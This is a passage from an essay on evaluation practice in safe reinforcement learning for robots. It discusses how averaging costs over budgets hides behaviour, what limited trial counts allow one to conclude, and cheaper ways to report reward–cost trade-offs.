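Average cost also doesn't show whether unsafe steps are consecutive or isolated. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) addresses this by measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it over episodes. Suppose one robot takes 100 consecutive unsafe steps in a quarter of its episodes and none in the rest, while another takes 25 isolated ones in every episode. Both have an average cost of 25, but they score 25 and 1 on the new measure.

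### Averages over several budgets

Offline studies often test several budgets and publish the average, as Brahmanage and Kumar did for BCRL. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) averages each score over three cost budgets, three seeds and 20 test episodes. It divides the cost by the budget before averaging, and counts a method as safe if the average is below 1.

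Two invented methods show what this can hide. X adapts to its budget, and Y behaves the same way whatever the budget is.

| Budget | Cost of X | Reward of X | Cost of Y | Reward of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| Published average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The published rows are identical, and both methods count as safe, but Y exceeds the strictest budget by 37% and leaves most of the loosest one unused. Dividing by the budget also makes one unit of cost count four times as much at a budget of 10 as at 40.

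*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods at three cost limits, and some baselines incur a higher cost when the limit is stricter. Averaging over the limits would hide this. Papers that report an average over three limits already have three points per method, so they could publish the points separately without extra training.

### Reasons to report one point

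The most obvious reason for reporting a single point is that a curve takes more computing. The 25-weight sweep by Spoor and colleagues took roughly 46,000 core-hours, and large vision-language-action models need far more computing per run. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tests limits of 20 and 40, notes that some of its baselines need a new policy for every limit, whereas its own policy can adapt to several.

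Some robots also have to meet one fixed limit. If a factory sets a maximum contact force, its engineers have little use for a policy that succeeds more often at twice that force. Ray and colleagues argued that a robot that already meets its safety requirement gains nothing from being even safer.

A single point may be too few, because training often misses the budget. On the Goal task with a cost budget of 25, the three methods that Spoor and colleagues compared ended at average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. An engineer who has to stay under 25 would need to train with a tighter budget and would want to know how much return that sacrifices. With the gradient-updated multiplier, lowering cost by one unit reduces return by about one point.

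On real robots, the shortage is in test episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 successes in 20 trials still leave a 95% lower bound of 83.2% on the true success rate. The bound p for n successes in n trials comes from

$$p^n=0.025$$

If the engineers spread the same 20 trials over four caution settings, even five successes in five trials would give a lower bound of only 48% on the success rate at each setting. Rare violations take even more trials to measure. By the same formula, it takes 368 trials in a row without a violation to bring the upper bound on the violation rate below 1%. When robot time is limited, it is often better to measure one setting carefully.

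*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) observes that success rate is the dominant measure in robot learning, especially on physical robots, and that papers often include little or no information about the number of runs or what counted as success.

### Cheaper ways to show the trade-off

The simplest improvement is to report results at two budgets, one on a steep part of the curve and one on a flat part, such as the 15 and 40 that Spoor and colleagues recommend for Goal. In their results on Circle, the ranking of methods changes with the budget. A fixed weight gives the highest return at a budget of 10 and the PID-updated multiplier gives the lowest, but at 25 the PID-updated multiplier gives the highest. The differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so this reversal could be chance.

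It takes at least three points to show a knee in the frontier, because two give only a slope. On a new task, nobody knows in advance where the frontier is steep. A quick sweep of one baseline that takes little compute can find the steep part, and slower methods then need to be run only at the two or three most informative budgets. Policies that take a budget as an input can supply more points without further training.

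If a paper can include only one sweep, sweeping the strongest baseline is usually more useful than sweeping the new method. If the new method's single point lies above the baseline's whole curve, the new method is better at that violation rate, whatever setting the baseline should have had. The three papers in the count that vary only their own method can't rule out that a better baseline setting would have matched their results.

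Researchers can also rescore recorded episodes under different thresholds, which takes no new robot time. *SafeVLA-Bench* did this with eight other sets of thresholds. Rescoring shows how much a ranking depends on the definition of a violation, but not how a robot would behave if it were trained for a stricter limit.

Researchers may also already have the data for a rough curve. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned a regularisation coefficient separately for each task to improve the trade-off, then published the settings that worked best. The unpublished runs could have shown how reward and cost changed with the coefficient. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting the number of seeds and the search range for important settings, along with success, violations, their severity and efficiency. Reporting the reward and cost of each tuning run as well would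 take one more table.
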